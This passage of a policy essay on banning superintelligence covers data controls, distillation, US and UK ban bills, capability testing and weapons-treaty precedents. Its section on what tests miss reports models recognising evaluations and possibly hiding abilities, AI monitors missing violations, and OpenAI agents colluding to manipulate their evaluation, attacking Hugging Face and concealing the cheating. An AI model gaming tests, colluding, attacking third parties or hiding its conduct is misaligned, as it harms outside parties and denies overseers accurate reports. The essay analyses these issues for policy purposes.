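If public data makes filters easy to undo, governments could keep new dangerous data from becoming public. The American policy on risky virus research exempts most purely computational work, so it leaves this gap open. At a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels:

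| Level | Examples of data | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Providers log and monitor downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species | Users must also prove who they are |
| 3 | How easily viruses that infect people spread, or evade immunity | Officials approve each use |
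| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread better or do more harm | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. They could not take away any model they trained on the most hazardous data.

The proposal avoids some weaknesses of earlier controls. It would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. An independent board would write specific rules, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The judges in Bernstein's encryption case had objected that officials faced no such limits.

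A restriction would apply only to newly created data, because the rest is already public. It could still be worthwhile for two reasons. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models got good at a particular virus family only after training on data from that family. Relatively few people can produce measurements of how a virus behaves, because the laboratory work is expensive. But some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from genetic sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels would need revision if such models get good enough.

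There is no agreement yet on which data is dangerous. Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert guidance and are making their best guess about what to leave out. The scheme would also need every country with major biology laboratories to adopt similar rules. Even if it worked perfectly, it would slow the development of one dangerous skill without limiting general capability.

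### Holding code to 5 percent

AI research is the skill that matters most to a ban. Scher suggests limiting code to 5 percent of the tokens in a model's training data to stop anyone from building a model that can do it.

Scher gives no experiment to support the 5 percent figure, which can still amount to a great deal of code. Developers often train with about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about 1.8 trillion tokens, and 5 percent of that is about 90 billion tokens of code. That is 300 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach a model the biology missing from its training data. A smaller model could train on even more code within the same compute limit.

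A percentage limit on code is also easy to get around, because a developer can add other text to lower the percentage or keep only the best code. A limit on the total number of code tokens would make adding other text useless, but inspectors would still have to decide what counts as code. For example, a textbook chapter on sorting algorithms teaches programming in ordinary English, and a computer-checked mathematical proof is a program.

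The limit would not affect existing models that have learned from much more code. Someone who obtained a new, compliant model could also fine-tune it on public code, probably with far less compute than would require approval.

### How inspectors might check training data

Inspectors would need to know what data the developer used and whether the rules allowed it. The second question is easier because software can sort a trillion tokens, which no human could read. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, and a similar program could measure how much code the data contains or search it for forbidden biology.

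Verifying that a developer has handed over the real data is much harder. A company could cheat by showing inspectors a clean dataset and training on a different one. Scher points to methods that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 for proving which data went into a model, but says they need more research before anyone can use them.

To check that a model was trained on the declared data, inspectors could require the developer to save copies of it throughout training. They would pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them with the declared data, and see whether they got the later copy. This takes extra compute, and the result may not match exactly even if the developer was honest, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. Inspectors would also need access to the model and its data, which companies guard closely.

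Rules against better data would be even harder to enforce. Developers improve training text partly by choosing better pages, so an inspector might find only ordinary public documents in the finished collection and see no violation. Scher suggests simpler rules, such as limits on how much text AI may generate, which models may generate it and on what subjects. But enforcing these rules requires software that can recognize AI-written text, which is already common on the web.

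These restrictions would not affect training on a hidden cluster, and they would give governments some control over the information in every legal model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, warns that simple keyword filters can remove specific facts or historical events, and that more advanced filters can remove viewpoints. If officials altered a public dataset, they could also influence models built elsewhere by developers who didn't know about the changes. A treaty could reduce the danger by making its list of forbidden subjects public, but attackers could use a list of dangerous biology to learn what to look for.

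### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also use another model's outputs as training data, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it can also copy the skills of a competitor's model for a fraction of what they cost to develop.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day,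 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The last two counts overlap, so they can't be added.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models and said that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and at least one detail in the agencies' advisory seems inconsistent with release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 first came out in January 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain part of this. I trust the claim that distillation happens on a large scale more than the claim that Chinese progress mainly depends on it.

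The methods matter for a ban because a covert project could use them too. The companies bought access through resellers that hide the customer's identity, and their software switched to another route when one was blocked. The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspects, subtly change the answers they give those suspects, and look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance. Anthropic's counts kept rising after it first exposed the practice, so detection had not stopped it by summer.

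As long as companies may sell access to existing models, anyone can pay for that access and train a new model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, would mostly help a project catch up with the existing models, as the first section noted. But it could also defeat a filter on training data, since a group without the removed documents could ask an unfiltered model to explain the subject. Companies can watch for this on their own servers, but nobody can once people have downloaded the model.

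### Data that a system makes for itself

A more basic problem with data limits is that a system can sometimes produce its own data. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The program can check code by running tests and mathematics by verifying proofs. The model's correct answers then become new training data that didn't come from an outside source.

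This works very well in games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepSeek used automatic marking to train R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, to solve mathematics and programming problems without first showing it human-written reasoning.

However, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of text. If a model never solves a problem, it has no successful attempts to learn from. A filter that removed all code might therefore block this route to programming skill, but a 5 percent limit would not, because the 90 billion tokens it allows are plenty to start with.

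The method also takes compute, but perhaps not much. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 programming problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. At two operations per parameter per token, the million attempts take 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The hidden 16-chip cluster could produce them in about six hours at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, but even at 10 percent the cluster would need only about a day. A larger model would need more time, and many rounds might be necessary, but a limit on outside data would not prevent any of this.

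AI research is harder to practice this way. A program can measure whether a new training method works, but only after someone has trained a model with it. If each attempt took as long as Jaffe and Sherburn allowed, the same 16 chips could complete only about 3,500 in a year, compared with a million programming attempts in a day or so. Shorter experiments would give more practice, though they might fail to reveal some of the best ideas.

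Dangerous biology is harder still, because no program can reliably tell from a genetic sequence how easily a new virus would spread between people, so finding out takes laboratory work. The objection is therefore weakest against tiers for biological data and strongest against limits on mathematics and code. It is less clear how much practice at checkable problems improves a model at other tasks. If the improvement is large, data limits would do little to slow general capability.

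### What data limits could still do

Governments could use data limits to make legal models less useful to violators. The medical-imaging company needs scans and medical text, and probably very little code. If the treaty allowed such projects only the data they need, a thief who stole the finished model would have a poor starting point for AI research. But the company would have a less useful product, since a model that cannot program can do less in a hospital's computer systems.

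Private training environments are also worth protecting. Like new virus measurements, they can be expensive to make, and many have never been public. Scher suggests securing them along with companies' unpublished methods. He expects this to delay secret projects at first but not to give lasting assurance. AI systems that can write code can also help write new tasks and tests.

Withdrawing the strongest models from sale would limit distillation more than any other measure, but it would be unpopular and would not recover answers that people have already saved.

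A covert project can replace most missing data by using more compute, either to generate its own data or to retrain a stolen model. Data limits would therefore slow it most while chips were still scarce. As methods improved and a small cluster could do more, data limits would weaken along with the compute cap.

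## Bills that ban superintelligence by what it can do

A capability-based prohibition forbids an AI system because of what it can do, so it does not weaken as AI comes to need less compute. Someone who built superintelligence on 16 hidden chips would still have broken the law. The law would also cover a new kind of AI that needed few chips from the start.

Lawmakers introduced two such bills in September 2026, one in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament. Neither is close to becoming law.

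### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

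The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that it would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

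The department would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who tried to break or get around the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means the government dissolves them.

The permanent ban does not depend on compute, but the pause is an ordinary compute cap and would become less effective over time, like the others. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model trained legally three years from now with just under 10^25 FLOP would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today.

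The power to destroy forbidden systems is also limited, because a system that met the takeover test could, by definition, overthrow the government that ordered its destruction. The power would be most useful against weaker systems that met only the human-level test, or against files that nobody was running.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It appears not to have advanced since. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

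### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the British bill on September 8. The campaign group ControlAI had written a draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. This definition does not compare AI with people. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same definition from Sobel's bill, though other details may have changed.

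The draft contains these main offenses:

| Offense | Maximum penalty for an individual |
| --- | --- |
| Intentionally developing superintelligence, or helping to | Life in prison |
| Recklessly risking its development | Life in prison |
| Intentionally deploying or operating it | Life in prison |
| Intentionally working to automate AI research | Life in prison |
| Failing to take required precautions in training | A fine set by ministers |
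| Hiding information or obstructing inspectors | Two years in prison |

A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the offenses that carry a life sentence. The court would also have to confiscate the relevant models, data, code and hardware, and normally order their destruction. Following a voluntary safety code would not be a defense to a charge of intentional development.

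The offenses cover only work done substantially in the United Kingdom, so a company could move its research abroad. The draft would therefore require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Sobel counts over 125 parliamentarians in a broader coalition for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

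The UK government had already refused to back a ban, though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Ministers prefer to have existing regulators control most AI "at the point of use", according to a written answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach could miss a system that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

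Parliament had scheduled the bill's next stage, its second reading, for November 13, but probably did not debate it that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) dates that first debate to November 19. Bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support.

Burnham has since become more worried about AI. On November 30 he warned about systems that could build themselves without human control and called for international agreement on four guardrails, including human control and independent checks on developers. His announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not propose a ban.

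### Whether the bans cover today's models

The human-level test depends on which humans the court compares the model with. Leading models of late 2026 already match an average adult at a broad range of mental tasks, such as programming, translation and answering scientific questions. If the standard is an average adult, the official summary's wording probably covers these models.

A comparison with experts is harder to settle. Without human help, OpenAI's agents complete almost half of its research tasks that last several hours. AI leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) attributes these company figures to a letter to Burnham from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5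 also used chips more efficiently than the best human experts.

But OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on more than half of those tasks. METR found that Anthropic needed people for the most important parts of its research. Claude Fable 5 also agreed with experts' judgments of research proposals less often than another researcher would. A court that required models to match experts at nearly everything would probably find that none does yet.

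The phrase "broad range" sets a lower standard than that. A model that matches experts at 500 kinds of office work and fails at 500 others still matches them across a broad range of tasks, and its failures may not matter legally.

The bill may be narrower than its summary. Stan describes its text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only matched people in many of them would not be covered. The separate pause on "advanced AI" also suggests that Sanders and Casar do not think today's leading models are superintelligence, since a pause would be unnecessary if the permanent ban already covered them. A judge could use that to read the ban narrowly, but a company that might be dissolved would still want clearer wording.

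Sobel's definition is weak in a different way because it does not require the AI system to act on its own. In November a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If hackers used an ordinary AI tool, a prosecutor could argue that the tool had circumvented the government and damaged national security. A court would probably require something closer to superintelligence, but the draft does not define "serious damage".

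Lawmakers have tried other wordings. A 2025 US bill by Senator Josh Hawley would require the government to assess AI systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match human cognition in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to escape control, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. An earlier British amendment referred to systems that could autonomously compromise national security and "escape human oversight", as quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

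| Definition | Would it cover leading models of late 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| Matches people in a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar's summary) | Probably, if compared with average adults |
| Beats people in most tasks (the bill text, according to Stan) | Probably not, if compared with experts |
| Could disempower humanity (Sanders and Casar) | Probably not, but tests cannot prove it |
| Could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state (Sobel) | Probably not, but the wording is loose |
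| Works autonomously, matches people in most domains and may modify itself (Hawley) | Arguably some parts of it |

### Crossing the line by accident

Even a precise definition would face a legal objection. People should be able to find out whether an act is a crime before they do it, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to make that possible. But an AI developer cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce. Two companies could take the same precautions and run similar experiments, and only one might end up with a forbidden system.

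In criminal law, whether an accident is punished usually depends on what the defendant intended. The American summary sets penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions, and an attempt normally requires intent. A company that produced superintelligence while trying to build a better assistant might therefore escape punishment. Requiring proof of intent would also give companies a reason not to find out what their next model might be able to do.

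ControlAI's draft avoids this by punishing recklessness as well. Prosecutors would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and that the developer either ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. This is fairer than punishing every accident, but juries would struggle to decide what a reasonable developer would do because experts disagree so much about the risk.

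Timing is a more serious problem. A court can punish most crimes after they happen, but a ban on superintelligence has already failed if the evidence is a working superintelligence. Someone must therefore stop the developer before the system is built.

### Banning the steps before superintelligence

One approach is to ban or restrict precursors, which are abilities and activities that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. ControlAI's draft lists four abilities: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Under the draft, an AI has one of these abilities only if it can use it without meaningful human direction.

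Developers would have to take precautions against improving these abilities, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the relevant behavior. If a project materially improved one of them anyway, the court would presume that the project had created a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had handled the risk unreasonably.

In practice, this could stop most frontier development in Britain. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), reported in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Much of the skill involved is general programming and problem solving, so almost any model that is much better overall would also be better at hacking. The draft covers this case by requiring precautions against improvements that carry over from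 one ability to another. Supporters of a ban might welcome such a broad rule, but Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would probably have to stop or move much of its work.

The draft also bans work toward automated AI research. This partly answers the objection about accidents, because developers know when they are handing research over to an AI. The ban would also affect a practice that is already common. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI says its researchers each direct nearly six eight-hour days of AI work for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of 2026. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) records Burnham reading a passage from the institute's letter warning that this use of AI is speeding up development.

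The draft leaves a loophole. It treats research as automated only if the AI influences the goals or methods and nobody has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore avoid the definition by paying someone to approve each of these stages without understanding them. The draft excludes "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines hacking and the other precursor abilities, but not when it defines automated research.

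That kind of approval would be tempting at the scale companies now work at. On Anthropic's internal platform, about 30,000 AI agents run at the same time. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 of their records, and people looked at about 50.

The draft handles accidental discoveries better than the MIRI treaty does. It would require ministers to create a system that protects people who report unexpected results, provided they had taken the required precautions. The medical-imaging company that accidentally found a better general training method would therefore have a reason to report it, which it would not have under the treaty.

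### Requiring proof of safety first

Another answer is to make developers show that a system is safe before building or releasing it. The charters in the American bill could work this way, depending on the department's rules. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would have to wait, whereas under an ordinary criminal law the government has to prove its case.

However, real proof may not exist. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors, says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliable shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A regulator who insisted on proof would therefore be banning such systems indefinitely. One who accepted less would have to rely heavily on tests, and company lobbyists would argue over how good the results had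 to be.

A requirement for advance approval also doesn't stop a covert project that never applies. Capability bans make that project illegal however much compute it uses, but inspectors still need a way to find it.

### What tests can miss

Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. The testers may have given poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early, and someone could later train the model further. The American summary includes systems that people can "easily" modify to reach human level, so testers would also have to try modifications, and they could never try them all. The $50 attack on the filtered biology models shows how cheap a modification can be.

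Testing for takeover ability is harder still. The direct test would be to let a system try to disempower humanity, so testers have to use safer substitutes, such as hacking exercises, and guess how the abilities they measure would combine in a real attempt.

Models also recognize many tests as tests. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognized that it was being tested in 85 percent of the AI Security Institute's test runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. Good results are less reassuring when the model recognizes the test, although that does not mean it hid anything.

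A simple calculation shows how much less. Suppose testers run n independent trials and never see a dangerous ability. With 95 percent confidence, they can say that the model would show it in no more than a share p of similar runs, where

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 trials, p is about 3 percent. But if the model recognizes 85 of them as tests and hides the ability in those, only the other 15 are informative, and p rises to about 18 percent. The testers would also need to know which 15 those were, which is getting harder because newer models increasingly solve complex problems without writing out their reasoning.

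Using AI to check other AI does not solve this yet. Astra missed 19 percent of known violations when it checked another model's behavior, and 51 percent when it could also read that model's written reasoning.

Tests can even cause harm. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together for five days to manipulate their evaluation. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

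ControlAI's draft would let government inspectors test a company's system without the company watching, and would forbid the company from keeping copies of the tests. These rules would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but would not stop the model from detecting that it was being tested.

Regulators could allow for these errors by intervening well before a model seemed dangerous. The draft lets ministers order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time if a precursor ability is approaching a level that threatens national security, even if nobody has broken the law. But a wide safety margin would stop many harmless projects, and their developers would have no simple way to show that the projects were safe.

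### The European Union's mixed approach

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the American pause, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

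The European Commission can still apply the extra rules to a model below that figure after considering its size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model, and the Commission can change the compute threshold as technology improves.

Combining a compute threshold with official designation suits a ban better than using either test alone. Developers can check before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, and officials can designate an efficient model that stays below it. But designation works only after officials learn that the model exists and can judge its abilities, so a hidden project would escape both tests.

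The European rules can also tolerate more mistakes. If the Commission wrongly designates a model, its developer has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but can keep selling it. Under the American or British bill, the same mistake could lead to prison or the destruction of the model.

The AI Act also applies mainly when a company puts a model on the market. As ai-monitor points out, companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. A ban would have to cover those models too, since a company could use them to build superintelligence without selling it.

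## The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The American and British bills define superintelligence broadly so that they still cover AI systems built with new methods. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened in 1993, use similarly broad wording. Whether they ban a germ or chemical depends on its intended use, because the same materials and skills have ordinary uses.

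### Banning a purpose

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty that banned chlorine would shut down ordinary industry, but one that left it off a list of banned chemicals would let armies use it again. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, the Chemical Weapons Convention was also meant to cover chemicals that nobody had developed yet, which no list could name.

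Its drafters therefore used the general purpose criterion. Under this rule, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas attacks. The type and amount must also fit that purpose. For example, a water company may keep chlorine in tanks but not in artillery shells. The Trench traces the idea to League of Nations experts in the years after the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same rule to germs and toxins.

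The chemical treaty has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but they only determine which ones countries must declare and open to inspection. Inspectors can measure the quantity of a named chemical more easily than they can judge someone's intentions.

A recent case shows why the broader rule is useful. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on the schedules, but the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin, as he recounts in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

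### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972 and set up Biopreparat the following year. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization. It did make vaccines and other medical products, but it also secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, about half of everyone in the Soviet germ weapons program. He had run a factory in Kazakhstan that could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency. The weapons work continued until President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in April 1992.

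The program came close to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. This was believable because livestock in the region do catch anthrax, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. American officials suspected a leak, but when Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

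Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They published this in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

The West learned how large the program was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments pressed Soviet leaders privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts knew from Pasechnik what to look for, and they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research. But their hosts had cleaned the laboratories and rehearsed their answers, and admitted nothing.

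Alibek helped organize that deception. In December 1991 he toured American sites and found no sign of the secret weapons program that his superiors had used to justify their own. He moved to the United States the next year and gave an insider's account of Biopreparat. Russia never let foreign experts into its military biological laboratories.

### Why the biological treaty still has no inspectors

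From 1995, treaty members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspicious sites. By 2001 the draft was 210 pages long, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*, and most participating countries supported it as the basis for a final agreement.

The United States rejected the draft protocol on July 25, 2001. Its negotiator, Mahley, argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk. Whitehair and Brugger report that the United States also refused to endorse further negotiations on the same approach, and that the talks collapsed. They might have failed anyway, because several other governments had demands that the draft did not meet.

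The 1991 visits give Mahley's first argument some support, since experts with a defector's help still could not get proof. But the visits made the experts more suspicious, and without the treaty changes, the visits depended on Soviet permission. The United States also had its own activities to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory, both for defensive research. A purpose-based rule may allow this, but an inspector would find much the same equipment in an illegal program.

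Members began a new round of talks in 2022. Decisions require consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have recently objected. By late August 2026, negotiators had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that they still disagreed about how far countries may restrict transfers of biological materials and technology. The last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026. Even if it succeeds, it will not create inspections, because the text on verification mainly sets out what future discussions should cover.

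### Chemical inspections

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons, destroy them while inspectors watch, and open chemical plants to routine checks. The OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, including 130 at plants that make chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules.

This system has worked well for weapons that governments declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, according to Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018. Inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes in total, including other countries' smaller stockpiles. Destroying the American stockpile reportedly cost more than $50 billion.

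To check for undeclared weapons, any member of the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country can protect unrelated secrets, but it must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The MIRI draft treaty on AI, by contrast, lets a suspected country block an inspection if it has a seat on that treaty's council.

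No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In 2014, as reports of gas attacks in Syria continued, Uzumcu found no member willing to request one, and he had no authority to order one himself. Governments may worry that an inspection that found nothing would appear to clear a guilty country, or that the accused country would demand an inspection in return. A treaty on AI could reduce this problem by letting its technical body start inspections itself.

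### Syria

On August 21, 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. A UN team that was already in the capital to investigate earlier reports collected samples, and two laboratories independently found sarin in them. According to Associated Press (2026), Syria joined the treaty to avoid American air strikes and declared 26 sites. Uzumcu says the declared weapons were gone in less than a year.

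The attacks continued. Since nobody would request a challenge inspection, Uzumcu set up a fact-finding mission. After attackers ambushed its convoy, its investigators worked from neighboring countries, where they interviewed victims and medical staff and collected samples. They examined more than 70 allegations and confirmed 20. A separate team, run jointly with the UN, blamed Syrian forces for several attacks before Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The OPCW then created its own team to identify attackers. In January 2026 that team published its findings on an attack in October 2016.

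OPCW inspectors had noticed gaps in Syria's declaration by 2014 but could not prove that it was false while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government opened sites to inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, as UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of hidden weapons. They included more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*

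More than 100 sites may have been part of Syria's chemical weapons program, about four times as many as Assad's government declared. Even with a cooperative government, some evidence has disappeared. Inspectors planned to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base in January 2026, but someone had sent them to a scrapyard the month before. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts his country can ever produce a completely accurate declaration.

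The United States bombed Syria after two of the later attacks, in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The penalty was largely symbolic, and members lifted it in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

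### The Novichok attacks

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. Another insider, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the program to the public in a Moscow newspaper in 1992. The authorities arrested him but later dropped the case. Russia never declared Novichoks to the OPCW.

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone put a Novichok on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived. A local woman died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. British government scientists identified the chemical, and an OPCW team confirmed the identification from its own samples. The OPCW did not say who was responsible. British police identified the suspects, Russian military intelligence officers,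 partly from security camera footage and travel records. Russia denied involvement.

Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 OPCW members added Novichoks to the schedules. These measures did not prevent another attack in August 2020, when Navalny fell ill on a flight in Russia. A German military laboratory found that he had been exposed to a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. Navalny recovered. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and Navalny's death in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

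### What inspections added

The table shows how long it took to get strong evidence in five of these cases.

| Violation | When it began | Strong evidence | Delay | Main source of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A defector |
| Sverdlovsk leak | April 1979 | 1992 to 1994 | 13 to 15 years | Hidden tissue samples, Yeltsin's admission and Meselson's study |
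| Ghouta attack | August 2013 | September 2013 | Under 4 weeks | Samples from the site and victims |
| Syria's false declaration | 2013 | May 2026 | Over 12 years | A new government |
| Salisbury attack | March 2018 | April 2018 | Under 6 weeks | Samples from the site and victims |

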